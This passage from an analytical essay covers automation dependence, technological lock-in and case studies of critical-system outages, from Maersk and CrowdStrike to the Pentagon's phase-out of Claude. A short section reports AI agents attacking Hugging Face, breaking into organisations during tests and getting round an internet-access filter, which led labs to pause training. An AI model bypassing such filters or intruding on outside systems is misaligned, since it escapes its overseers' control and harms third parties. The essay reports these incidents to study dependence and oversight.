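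Losing a skill matters more when other abilities depend on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) contrasts narrow deskilling, such as slower mental arithmetic in people who own calculators, with a broad loss of reasoning, writing and judgement. Calculators are reliable, and a person who can't do long division can still notice that a bill looks wrong, but someone whose general judgement has weakened may be unable to tell when the AI is mistaken. The paper presents broad deskilling as a risk, and there is less evidence for it than for the loss of particular skills.

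### Dismissed staff and scrapped equipment

Skills also disappear when the people who have them leave. If a freight firm loses a fifth of its remaining manual dispatchers each year and replaces none of them, about a third are left after five years and about a tenth after ten.

How long a firm takes to rebuild a skill depends heavily on how many of its workers still have it. Suppose a firm needs 100 dispatchers who can plan by hand, and each one can train two newcomers a year. If it starts with five, it has 15 after one year, 45 after two and 135 after three. If it starts with one, it needs five years. If nobody is left, the firm has to find a teacher elsewhere or work out the methods again from old records.

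The US nuclear weapons programme had to relearn how to make a material code-named Fogbank. It stopped making the material around 1990 and later dismantled the plant. When it needed more to refurbish an ageing warhead, it had few records of the process and almost all the experts had retired or left, the Government Accountability Office reported in 2009. The programme built a new plant, but the material failed to meet requirements. Staff eventually discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity no one knew was important, and that modern purification removed it. These problems added about $69 million in costs and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year. Computers did not cause this loss, but the case shows that an organisation with money and time may be able to recover even a skill that has nearly vanished.

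A lost skill is easier to relearn when others still teach it. In 2015, officers worried that an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation, so the US Naval Academy resumed lessons in navigating by the stars, which it had dropped nearly two decades earlier. Other schools had never stopped teaching the subject.

### Systems that come to rely on one another

The freight firm's customers also adapt to its software. A shop that can count on a delivery within an hour may keep two days' stock instead of ten and turn its storeroom into sales space. The shop's ordering program may read the positions of the firm's lorries directly. Even if the firm rehired every dispatcher, the shop would still lack the space it once used to store extra stock.

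Economists use the term path dependence for the way earlier choices restrict later ones. *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the subject, uses railways as an example. More than half the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart because George Stephenson used that width in the 1820s, copying it from tramways on which horses had pulled coal. Most engineers have since preferred something wider. But new wagons have to fit the old track and new track has to fit the old wagons, so the width has outlasted all the equipment Stephenson built.

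The economic historian Paul David listed three conditions that together produce this kind of lock-in:

- the parts of a system have to fit one another;
- a method becomes more useful as more people adopt it;
- people can't easily recover what they have invested in equipment or training.

Offices can become hard to change for similar reasons. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) compared the channels and codes through which an organisation's members share information to durable machinery. A firm that has arranged its forms, job titles and reporting lines around a program must replace all of these if it gives the program up, as Weizenbaum's bank would have had to do.

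The second condition, which economists call increasing returns, can be enough to determine which of two technologies everyone ends up buying. Arthur (1989) showed this with a simple model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Suppose half of all buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B. Each buyer gets a value of 10 from his favourite or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier user of the one he chooses. At first everyone buys his favourite. But if A happens to get more than 20 users ahead, even people who prefer B get more value from A, so everyone buys A from then on.

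The winner can also be the worse technology. In another version, all buyers value the two in the same way:

| Earlier users of the same technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next buyer | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of B to the next buyer | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first buyer chooses A because they would get 10 from A and only 4 from B, and each later buyer has even more reason to choose A. After 90 buyers, the next one gets 19 from A but would have got 31 from B if all the earlier buyers had chosen B.

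David's best-known example was the QWERTY keyboard. In his account, early typing schools happened to teach touch typing on QWERTY machines. Offices bought those machines because trained typists could use them, and typists learned QWERTY because offices had it. The Dvorak keyboard, which its supporters considered faster, came out in the 1930s and never caught on.

Arthur's and David's examples are about choosing between technologies, so they resemble supplier lock-in more than dependence on machines. But manual work can be thought of as a technology that is losing users. As more freight firms automate, colleges stop teaching manual dispatch and shops stop taking orders by telephone. Each firm that automates makes the old method a little less useful to the firms that still have it.

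### If leaving pays, why would anyone stay?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that harmful lock-in is much rarer than such stories suggest. *The Fable of the Keys* reports virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. The experiments that favoured Dvorak were dubious, and the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cited found an advantage for Dvorak of 2 to 6 percent at most, according to Puffert. Galbraith and Kay (2025) also call QWERTY's inferiority a misconception. Puffert notes, however, that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about the typing schools. QWERTY may well owe its dominance to history, then, but without much harm to typists.

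Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History*, argued that lock-in to an error that people could correct depends on "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions". Their general objection is that a bad arrangement gives somebody a reason to end it. If option B would eventually be worth 31 and option A only 19, the owner of B could sell it below cost to the first buyers and recover the money later. This requires that people can foresee which option will be better and can coordinate their choices.

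The reply works well when an organisation notices the problem early, suffers the consequences itself and still has an alternative. Stanford's endoscopy unit tried marking software for three months, found no significant improvement in detection and did not keep it, as Zhou recounts. Its doctors could go on working as they had before.

Market correction works less well when a fault appears only after the alternative has gone. David argued that lock-in may happen before anyone knows how the options will turn out. Market correction also fails when the harm falls on people who have no say in the decision, or when competitors would have to give up the system together. Some critical operations, such as air defence, have no market in which an entrepreneur could profit from a better arrangement. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for harmful lock-in in private markets, but acknowledged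 that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

Their view is also compatible with the automation argument. They deny that people often stay in an arrangement when leaving would bring a net gain. If the losses from leaving would exceed the gains, they regard staying as the efficient choice. In the automation argument, those losses keep growing until staying is the efficient choice, even with a serious fault.

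### A freight firm that waits too long

Suppose a freight firm hands its dispatching to a program. Going back to manual dispatch would cost $2 million now, and that cost rises by 60 percent a year as staff leave and customers adapt, reaching $2 × 1.6^*t* million after *t* years. The program has a hidden flaw that will cost the firm a total of $10 million if the firm discovers it and keeps using the program anyway.

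| Year in which the firm finds the flaw | Cost of reverting | Cost of continuing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $2.0 million | $10 million | Revert |
| 1 | $3.2 million | $10 million | Revert |
| 2 | $5.1 million | $10 million | Revert |
| 3 | $8.2 million | $10 million | Revert |
| 4 | $13.1 million | $10 million | Continue |
| 5 | $21.0 million | $10 million | Continue |

If the firm finds the flaw in year five, it leaves the program in place. The flaw is just as serious as it was in year three, and the managers' calculations are correct.

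A worse flaw extends the time limit only a little. If continuing cost $50 million instead of $10 million, reverting would be cheaper through year six, three years longer than before. Slowing the decay helps more. If the firm held regular drills and kept some dispatchers, so that the cost of reverting rose by 20 percent a year, reverting would be cheaper through year eight even with the $10 million flaw.

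The firm may still have little reason to pay for those drills. With them, reverting in year five would cost $5 million, which is $5 million less than living with the flaw. If the chance of such a flaw is one in ten, the drills are worth only $500,000 on average. A sensible manager would cancel them if they cost more than that over five years.

Suppose the flaw also does $40 million of damage to other people, perhaps through late medical deliveries. In year five, society would gain by paying $21 million to avoid $50 million of harm. But the firm compares the $21 million with only its own $10 million loss, so it keeps using the flawed system. Liebowitz and Margolis's reply would work only if somebody made the firm bear the rest of the cost, through a lawsuit, a fine or an insurance premium.

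In practice, the firm has more than two options. If the supplier can repair the flaw for $3 million, or a rival sells a sound program, the firm can fix the problem without using manual dispatchers. The table applies only to faults that nobody can repair in time, and most faults in business software probably can be.

### When every firm waits for the others

Competition can make a firm keep using a system even when reverting would otherwise be profitable. Puffert observes that railways are reluctant to change their gauge unless their neighbours do too, because a railway that converts alone can no longer exchange trains with them.

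Suppose ten freight firms have the same flawed program. Continuing to use it costs each firm $10 million, whatever the others do. A firm that reverts alone pays the cost in the table and also loses $5 million of business to its nine faster rivals. This extra loss shrinks in proportion to the number of rivals that also revert.

In year three, a firm that reverts alone loses $13.2 million, more than the $10 million it loses by continuing, so it continues. If all ten firms revert, each loses only $8.2 million. In this example, a firm gains by reverting only if at least six of its nine rivals do too. Without an agreement, all ten may keep the program even though each would be better off if they all dropped it. Competition also shortens the time they have, because a firm acting alone gains by reverting only through year one, while all ten acting together could gain through year three.

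This is the trust case from the previous section, and the firms could solve it by signing a contract that takes effect only once seven have joined, so that none risks going first. Railways in the American South did something similar in 1886. Most of their lines had rails five feet apart, and the companies agreed in advance on a date to narrow them. Over two days, workers moved one rail inward by three inches along more than 11,000 miles of track.

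A firm that promised to revert would do better by keeping the program if it could win more than $1.8 million of extra business while the others reverted. The industry would then need a regulator with the power to punish firms that broke the promise, and rival armies have no such regulator. Competition law may also limit what rival firms can agree among themselves. From year four onwards, no agreement helps, because reverting costs $13.1 million even if everyone does it.

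Ibrahim and colleagues warn that many organisations may buy the same AI systems and so share their weaknesses. A flaw that harms all ten freight firms gives them all a reason to act together, but it also leaves no healthy firm to copy, as in Christiano's scenario.

### Who gains if nobody stops

Some people want a system to continue because they earn money from it. Suppose a program brings its supplier $20 million a year, and its flaws cost five million customers $10 each per year. Together the customers lose $50 million a year, but few would spend an afternoon writing to a regulator to save $10. The supplier has good reason to spend millions on lawyers and lobbyists to keep the program running. The longer it runs, the more consultants, investors and officials depend on it, which is part of why entrenched technology is so hard to regulate.

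In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) say that profit motives, races between developers and failures to coordinate make other AI risks more likely and more severe. Companies may accept a known risk when profits are at stake.

But not everybody gains from continuing. Rival suppliers want to replace the program, and insurers may charge more for a system with no fallback. Workers can take either side. METR's developers would object to losing their tools, but Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were there to stop them. She thought operators valued their skills partly because they wanted to know they could take over.

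### Costly is not the same as impossible

All these mechanisms raise the cost of leaving, but the permanent version of the argument needs something close to an impossible exit.

The freight firm is far from that point. If the cost of reverting grew by 60 percent a year, it would reach $220 million after ten years, but no real firm would have to pay that much. If an entrepreneur could set up a new manual freight firm for $15 million, the old firm could copy it, so reverting could never cost much more than that. This limit exists because staff, lorries and teachers are available elsewhere. The limit is much higher for a whole society if every firm has automated, and the world as a whole has no outside supply to draw on.

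Even so, rebuilding can be slow as long as it finishes in time. The port in the first section, for example, could keep its flawed software running while new drivers trained. An exit becomes impossible only when the fault is too dangerous to tolerate during the rebuilding and no fallback can do the work in the meantime. Recovery times in real outages give some idea of how long a fallback would be needed.

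Partial fallbacks shorten the gap. Butler worried that the old methods could not support the larger population, and similarly, a freight firm that now moves 5,000 loads a day might manage only 1,000 by hand, which would ruin many of its customers. But 1,000 loads could still be enough to supply hospitals and food shops if somebody had decided beforehand which loads go first.

A society might also have the skills and the time but fail to use them. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight even though no system is working against them. People can often resume oversight they have merely neglected. But if those who want to go back can no longer command the money, votes or officials to do so, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, resuming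 oversight is much harder, and training more dispatchers would not help.

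## What has happened when critical systems were switched off?

People almost never switch off a critical system just to see what happens, so the best evidence on dependence comes from accidents, attacks and occasional orders to stop. In each case, one can ask how long the stoppage lasted, what people did in the meantime, what it cost and what they never got back.

Orders to stop using a critical system are rare, but in 2026 the US government told its armed forces to stop using an AI model just as a war was starting.

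### The Pentagon gives up Claude

Anthropic's terms for military users of Claude ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its chronology from a court opinion.

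On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but allowed a "Six Month phase out period" for agencies such as the Pentagon (Fortune, 2026). The United States attacked Iran the next day. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

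The Pentagon and Anthropic describe their dispute differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said before the deadline that the department had offered compromises (CBS News, *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*). He also said that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred AI from domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). His claim about weapons seems to conflict with the Pentagon's own directive, which does not ban autonomous weapons. In November he complained that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

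Anthropic said it had objected to only two uses, and it called the government's action "unprecedented and unlawful". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted a smooth handover that did not leave troops without tools during combat, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic and the Pentagon both said they were protecting human control. Anthropic wanted people to keep control of weapons, while the Pentagon wanted commanders, not a supplier, to decide how to use the software.

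### Spreadsheets and slow-rolling

Ma (2026) reports Michael's account that Pentagon leaders, including some behind the order, were shocked to discover how much they relied on Anthropic. Claude had become part of many other programs. Palantir had used Anthropic's coding tool to build many of the prompts and workflows in the Maven targeting system, so it would have to change the model and rebuild parts of the software.

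The best public account of the removal is a Reuters report from March, carried by Military Times. One official said staff were now using Microsoft Excel to do by hand some of the tasks Claude had done, such as searching large datasets. Developers expected to lose the agents they had built to sift data. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the change, and the information chief of another federal agency planned to do the same because he expected the two sides to settle. Like METR's developers, these people could work without the tool but did not want to.

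Joe Saunders, the head of a company that supplies the government with security software, told Reuters that replacing an existing system with a new one could require 12 to 18 months of recertification. But Michael told a conference the same month that he was "pretty confident" of meeting the six-month deadline. The leading models had similar workflows, he said, so "the disruption is, we think, minimal", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the tools in use against Iran.

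The deadline passed before the move was complete. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, that Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports his claim that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both.

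On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC had asked because several people, including former defence officials and contractors, said Claude was still in wide use. They said the department had used it as recently as the previous week for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. Several also said that Claude was embedded in Maven, which contradicts Michael. MyJoyOnline carries the full BBC report, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The department gave the same statement to MeriTalk, a trade publication, which reported it in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Neither the BBC nor MeriTalk could inspect the systems.

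On 20 November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He answered "Not for sort of war activities", and not for supply chain work or the things Anthropic refused to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer left open whether the department still used Claude for other work.

If the October statement is accurate, removing Claude took a little over seven months, so Michael's forecast on timing was wrong by about five weeks and Saunders's estimate was much too long for the department as a whole. One likely reason for the speed is that work on replacements began early. The government had approved xAI for classified work before the ban, and the Pentagon was already deploying OpenAI's models in March. The Pentagon has published no figures for hours lost or money spent, so it is harder to judge whether the disruption was minimal.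 According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but no court has tested that figure.

Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC the delay showed that such tools are "not just plug and play". Michael said the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model, whichever company made it.

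The case is mostly evidence about supplier lock-in, because other AI models took over Claude's work. Staff could also keep using Claude while they prepared the replacements. The only sign that anyone managed without AI is the official's remark about using Excel for some data searches. No public account describes commanders going back to choosing targets without AI, so the case provides almost no evidence about whether they could.

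This case does offer some evidence of how people decide whether to switch a system off. The government had declared Claude a threat to national security and then used it in a war for months. Perhaps officials never thought the danger was pressing. Or perhaps they did, but judged that removing Claude suddenly in wartime would be worse. The port director made a similar judgment when she left her cranes running.

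### Where the court case stands

Anthropic challenged two government designations, each made under a different law, and has won one case and lost the other. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation, finding that it violated the law it was based on and punished the company for speaking publicly about AI. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers risks from any supplier, so the judges did not require proof of hostile intent.

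The appeals court accepted the Pentagon's concern that lives might be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later resolved such refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

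On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would let the government punish companies for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government. Meanwhile the exclusion remains in force.

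### Carrying on by hand

The Pentagon had months to prepare, but Maersk, the Danish shipping group, had no warning when malware called NotPetya hit it on 27 June 2017. The malware spread through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program and wrecked Maersk's network within hours. Western governments later attributed it to Russian military intelligence. Maersk ran close to a fifth of the world's container shipping capacity.

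Maersk's ships could still sail, because the NotPetya malware had not reached their computers. But 17 of the group's 76 port terminals lost the software that showed what each ship was carrying, and lorries queued for miles outside the gates. Customers could not book on the website. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), by Andy Greenberg in *Wired*, describes how staff took bookings through private e-mail accounts and WhatsApp, kept lists in spreadsheets and taped paper documents to containers.

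Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, a job he would have expected to take six months. He said volumes fell by only 20 percent in that time, which is remarkable for manual work. But the figure is the company's own, and many of the containers were already booked or at sea when the computers failed.

Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million, or about a third of its usual ten-day revenue. Some staff told Greenberg they suspected the true figure was higher. Files that employees had kept only on their own computers were permanently lost.

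The recovery also depended on luck. Maersk had backups of most of its servers, but not of its domain controllers, the machines that record who may use which part of the network. It had about 150 of them, each with a copy of the others' data, and the malware had wiped all but one. The remaining one was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it off the network before the attack. The connection there was too slow to send the data, and nobody in the office had a British visa, so an employee carried the hard drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague who could fly to England. Without that drive, Maersk would have had to rebuild the records from scratch.

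A shipping company can make up for some lost work later, but a hospital often can't. On 3 June 2024 criminals encrypted the computers of Synnovis, a company that analyses blood and other samples for several large hospitals and many family doctors in London. Its laboratories could still test some samples, but staff had to print the results and carry them to the wards, which was much slower than sending them electronically. Other laboratories took some of the samples.

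Hospitals also struggled to match donated blood to patients quickly, so surgeons used more type O blood, which is safe for most people. The national blood service appealed for donors to replace it. The two worst-affected hospital groups postponed 1,710 operations and more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. Full recovery took months, and Synnovis put its costs at £32.7 million.

The NHS later linked the attack to harm in about 170 patients. Most cases were minor, but at least two were severe. In June 2025, managers at King's College Hospital said that one patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was among the contributing causes. The criminals also published patients' data.

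Individual cases like these are hard to interpret because some patients come to harm in any month, even without an attack. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay compared US hospitals before and after ransomware attacks with hospitals that had not been attacked. In the first week of an attack, the attacked hospitals treated 17 to 25 percent fewer patients. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, the death rate rose by more than a third. The researchers estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65.

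So losing a system can lead to deaths even when the fallback works. Doctors in these hospitals knew how to treat patients with paper records, but they couldn't treat as many patients or work as fast.

### A factory that could not run by hand

Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, detected an attack on its network on 31 August 2025 and shut down its own systems to contain it. Production stopped at its British plants and at factories abroad. The company told most production workers to stay at home. They still knew how to fit a door or an engine, but a modern car plant relies on software to work out which parts to deliver to which car and in what order, and thousands of workers can't do that on paper.

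The first production lines restarted on 8 October, after a shutdown of more than five weeks, and output returned to normal in mid-November. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that estimates the damage from cyberattacks, put the cost to the United Kingdom at about £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. Many were small suppliers that had no other large customer. The government offered to guarantee a £1.5 billion loan so that the carmaker could keep paying its suppliers. According to official statistics, the fall in car production alone took 0.17 percentage points off the country's economic output that September.

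The company's managers shut the systems down themselves. They accepted an enormous loss because they thought leaving the systems on would be worse, and because the firm had the money and credit to survive. Their choice is evidence that organisations don't always keep a system running when stopping it is expensive. But the danger was obvious, and it threatened their own company. People find it harder to switch off a system when its faults cause harm slowly and mostly to others.

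Car production is also not very critical. If a country makes no cars for five weeks, people can keep driving the ones they have. An electricity network or food distributor that similarly lacked a manual mode could not stay shut down for nearly as long.

### Repairs that needed people

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers that run Windows. Its program expected 21 pieces of information and received 20, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft. Many could not stay running long enough to receive the correction.

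The fault had spread over a network, but technicians had to repair most of those machines in person, one at a time, usually by starting each in a special mode and deleting one file. If each repair took 15 minutes, repairing all 8.5 million machines would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 working years. Some technicians also needed recovery keys to unlock encrypted machines, but their organisation kept the keys on a server that had crashed too.

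In the meantime, some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand, and many family doctors in England went back to pen and paper. CrowdStrike said that 97 percent of the affected systems were working again by 25 July. Delta Air Lines took longer than its rivals to recover because its program for matching crews to aircraft could not catch up with the backlog. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days and estimated its losses at $500 million. The insurance analytics company Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion in total.

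An outage can cause disruption that its length does not capture. Delta had to recover from both the crash and the disorder that built up while its computers were down. Crews were in the wrong cities, and every hour of delay made more of them unavailable under working-time rules.

Late on 19 October 2025, a database service in Virginia run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to much of the internet, became unreachable. According to Amazon's published account, the failure began in the automated programs that maintain the service's entry in the internet's address book. One program writes plans for which addresses to list, and three copies of another put the plans into effect.

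One of the three copies fell far behind. A second copy applied a newer plan and began deleting old ones. Just then, the slow copy overwrote the new plan with its outdated one, which the second copy then deleted as obsolete. This emptied the address entry and left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented all three copies from writing a new one. Each program had worked as designed, but in an order the designers had not foreseen. Engineers restored the entry by hand after about two and a half hours.

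Problems continued after that because another program, which keeps track of Amazon's physical servers, had lost contact with many of them during the outage. When it tried to reconnect to all of them at once, it fell so far behind that its attempts expired before it could finish them. Amazon acknowledged that its engineers had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. They slowed the flow of new work and restarted parts of the program until it caught up.

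A third automatic system checks whether servers are healthy and removes any that aren't. It was testing new servers before their network connections were ready, so it kept removing healthy servers and putting them back. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal, and connections improved. Most services were normal by mid-afternoon, about 15 hours after the outage began. Amazon then disabled the address-book automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

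During those hours people could not use some banking apps, payment services and government websites. Customers whose services could run in several regions were able to shift their work elsewhere, but most had to wait. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million, a range so wide that it gives little indication of the actual losses.

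Here, turning off parts of a fast, complex system helped. Amazon's engineers could do this because they had built the programs and could still work out what was wrong. Customers, such as a bank that rented its computers from Amazon, had no such engineers and no way to diagnose the problem, so they could only read the status page.

### Pauses at the AI laboratories

AI companies have also stopped some of their own work. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. For two weeks, it stopped the training meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

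Anthropic learned that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted cybersecurity tests run with outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI imposed a broader pause in September. It stopped a training run in which an agent had got round a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. It then said it would also pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the broader pause to that agent, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI's August pauses have ended, but it is unclear whether its September pause has ended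 or whether Anthropic has resumed all the outside tests.

These decisions show that companies in fierce competition can stop for a while at their own expense. They provide little evidence about dependence, because the companies only stopped developing models, and a hospital or bank that used a released model could keep using it. Pausing a training run is much easier than shutting down systems already in use.

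### Comparing the stops

| What stopped | For how long | What people did instead | Reported cost | What they did not get back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Seven months to remove, in use for much of that time | Used other AI models, and Excel for some searches | No public total | Probably some agents built on Claude |
| Maersk's computers, 2017 | About ten days | Used private e-mail, spreadsheets and paper | $250–300 million | Files on staff computers |
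| Blood testing in London, 2024 | Months until full recovery | Carried printed results, used other laboratories and type O blood | £32.7 million, with harm to about 170 patients | One life, in part, and patients' privacy |
| Windows computers running CrowdStrike, 2024 | Hours to more than a week | Used paper and repaired machines by hand | $5.4 billion for large US companies | Cancelled flights and appointments |
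| Jaguar Land Rover's production, 2025 | Five weeks, and about eleven until normal output | Sent workers home | £1.9 billion for the UK | Some lost sales and suppliers' income |
| Amazon Web Services in Virginia, 2025 | About 15 hours | Waited, or moved work to other regions | $38–581 million in insured losses | Some lost sales |
| Training and testing at AI laboratories, 2026 | Two weeks or more, with two end dates unclear | Did other work | Delay | No outside service stopped |

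The cases can't be ranked by cost, because some figures are a company's own losses, some cover a whole country, and others come from insurance models. The table also leaves out stops that went well. When a bank's main computer fails and the spare takes over within a minute, few people hear about it, so famous outages make fallbacks look worse than they usually are.

A more serious limit is that every organisation in the table could get help from something that had not failed. Maersk's other terminals kept working, and computer makers could sell it new machines. London's hospitals borrowed laboratories and blood. The Pentagon had three other AI suppliers, and the government could borrow on Jaguar Land Rover's behalf. Even CrowdStrike's update crashed less than 1 percent of the world's Windows computers.

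Such help runs out faster than one might expect as a failure spreads. Suppose ten equal laboratories serve a region and the working ones share the work of any that fail:

| Laboratories that fail | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work for each remaining laboratory, compared with normal | 1.11 times | 1.43 times | 2 times | 5 times |

Staff can manage 11 percent more work with some overtime. They might double their output for a few days by postponing everything that is not urgent. No laboratory can do five times its normal work. If all ten laboratories use the same software and it fails everywhere, none is left to take on the others' work. None of the cases in the table reached that point.

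These organisations also had people who remembered how to do the work without computers, and younger colleagues could copy them. An experienced shipping clerk in 2017 had probably started in an office that used telephones and fax machines, and many of London's doctors had trained with paper notes. Bainbridge's worry about plants that relied on their older operators' skills applies here too, because those clerks and doctors will retire. A hospital that coped with paper in 2024 may not cope in 2044 unless its staff have practised in between.

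## Would societies notice and pull back in time?

A hospital will be able to work with paper instead of computers in a 2044 emergency only if somebody decides years earlier that its staff should keep practising. The automation argument depends on most such decisions coming too late. Its critics reply that people have often protested against machines, regulated them and withdrawn them from use, and would do so again.

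### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes the risk worse. If companies replaced their workers and bent the law in their favour, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, Jedlička thinks they would also provoke resistance. He expects conflict between an "AI-loyalist" bloc, whose income depends on the industry, and people who have lost jobs or freedom to it. The conflict might end in a reversal, a revolution or a crackdown, but he thinks people are unlikely to lose power gradually without such conflict.

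He also expects countries to take different paths, because the United States, China and the European Union have very different laws and institutions. If he is right, the loss is less likely to be permanent, since a country that had kept its crane drivers could train new ones for a country that had lost them.

Jedlička's historical examples give this mixed support. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. The government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the mills kept mechanising. Farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale. Farmers could give them up easily, because the machines had saved them little money and plenty of labourers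 could still thresh by hand.

In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI to write scripts. They succeeded because the studios needed them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose this kind of leverage as AI systems replace them, so a similar strike might fail in 2043. Resistance would then work best early on, when people have the least to complain about.

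Jedlička acknowledges some of these limits, including that crushing a revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades and that some harms become visible only after a technology is entrenched, as with fossil fuels and climate change. He also warns against survivorship bias: societies have escaped many technological traps so far, but that doesn't guarantee they will escape the next one. He shows that gradual scenarios leave out a real force, but he doesn't estimate how strong it is.

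### Would careful organisations hold back?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make an argument that relies less on protest. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, much as electricity did, and that people and organisations will mostly stay in control. According to Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a model, building useful products and getting those products adopted. A laboratory can release a new model in months, but a hospital has to buy a product, test it, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator.

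They also think failures give organisations a reason to be careful. A firm whose self-driving car kills somebody may lose its licence and its customers. The incentive works best when people can trace the harm to the firm and the law makes the firm pay. Social media is their counter-example, because its harms are spread among many people and hard to attribute to one company.

A guide to the essay, published in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, restates the thesis. An AI system does good or harm only when somebody uses it, so employers, regulators and courts have many opportunities to intervene between its invention and its effects. Many limits on a system's power, such as rules about who may sign a contract, lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving itself.

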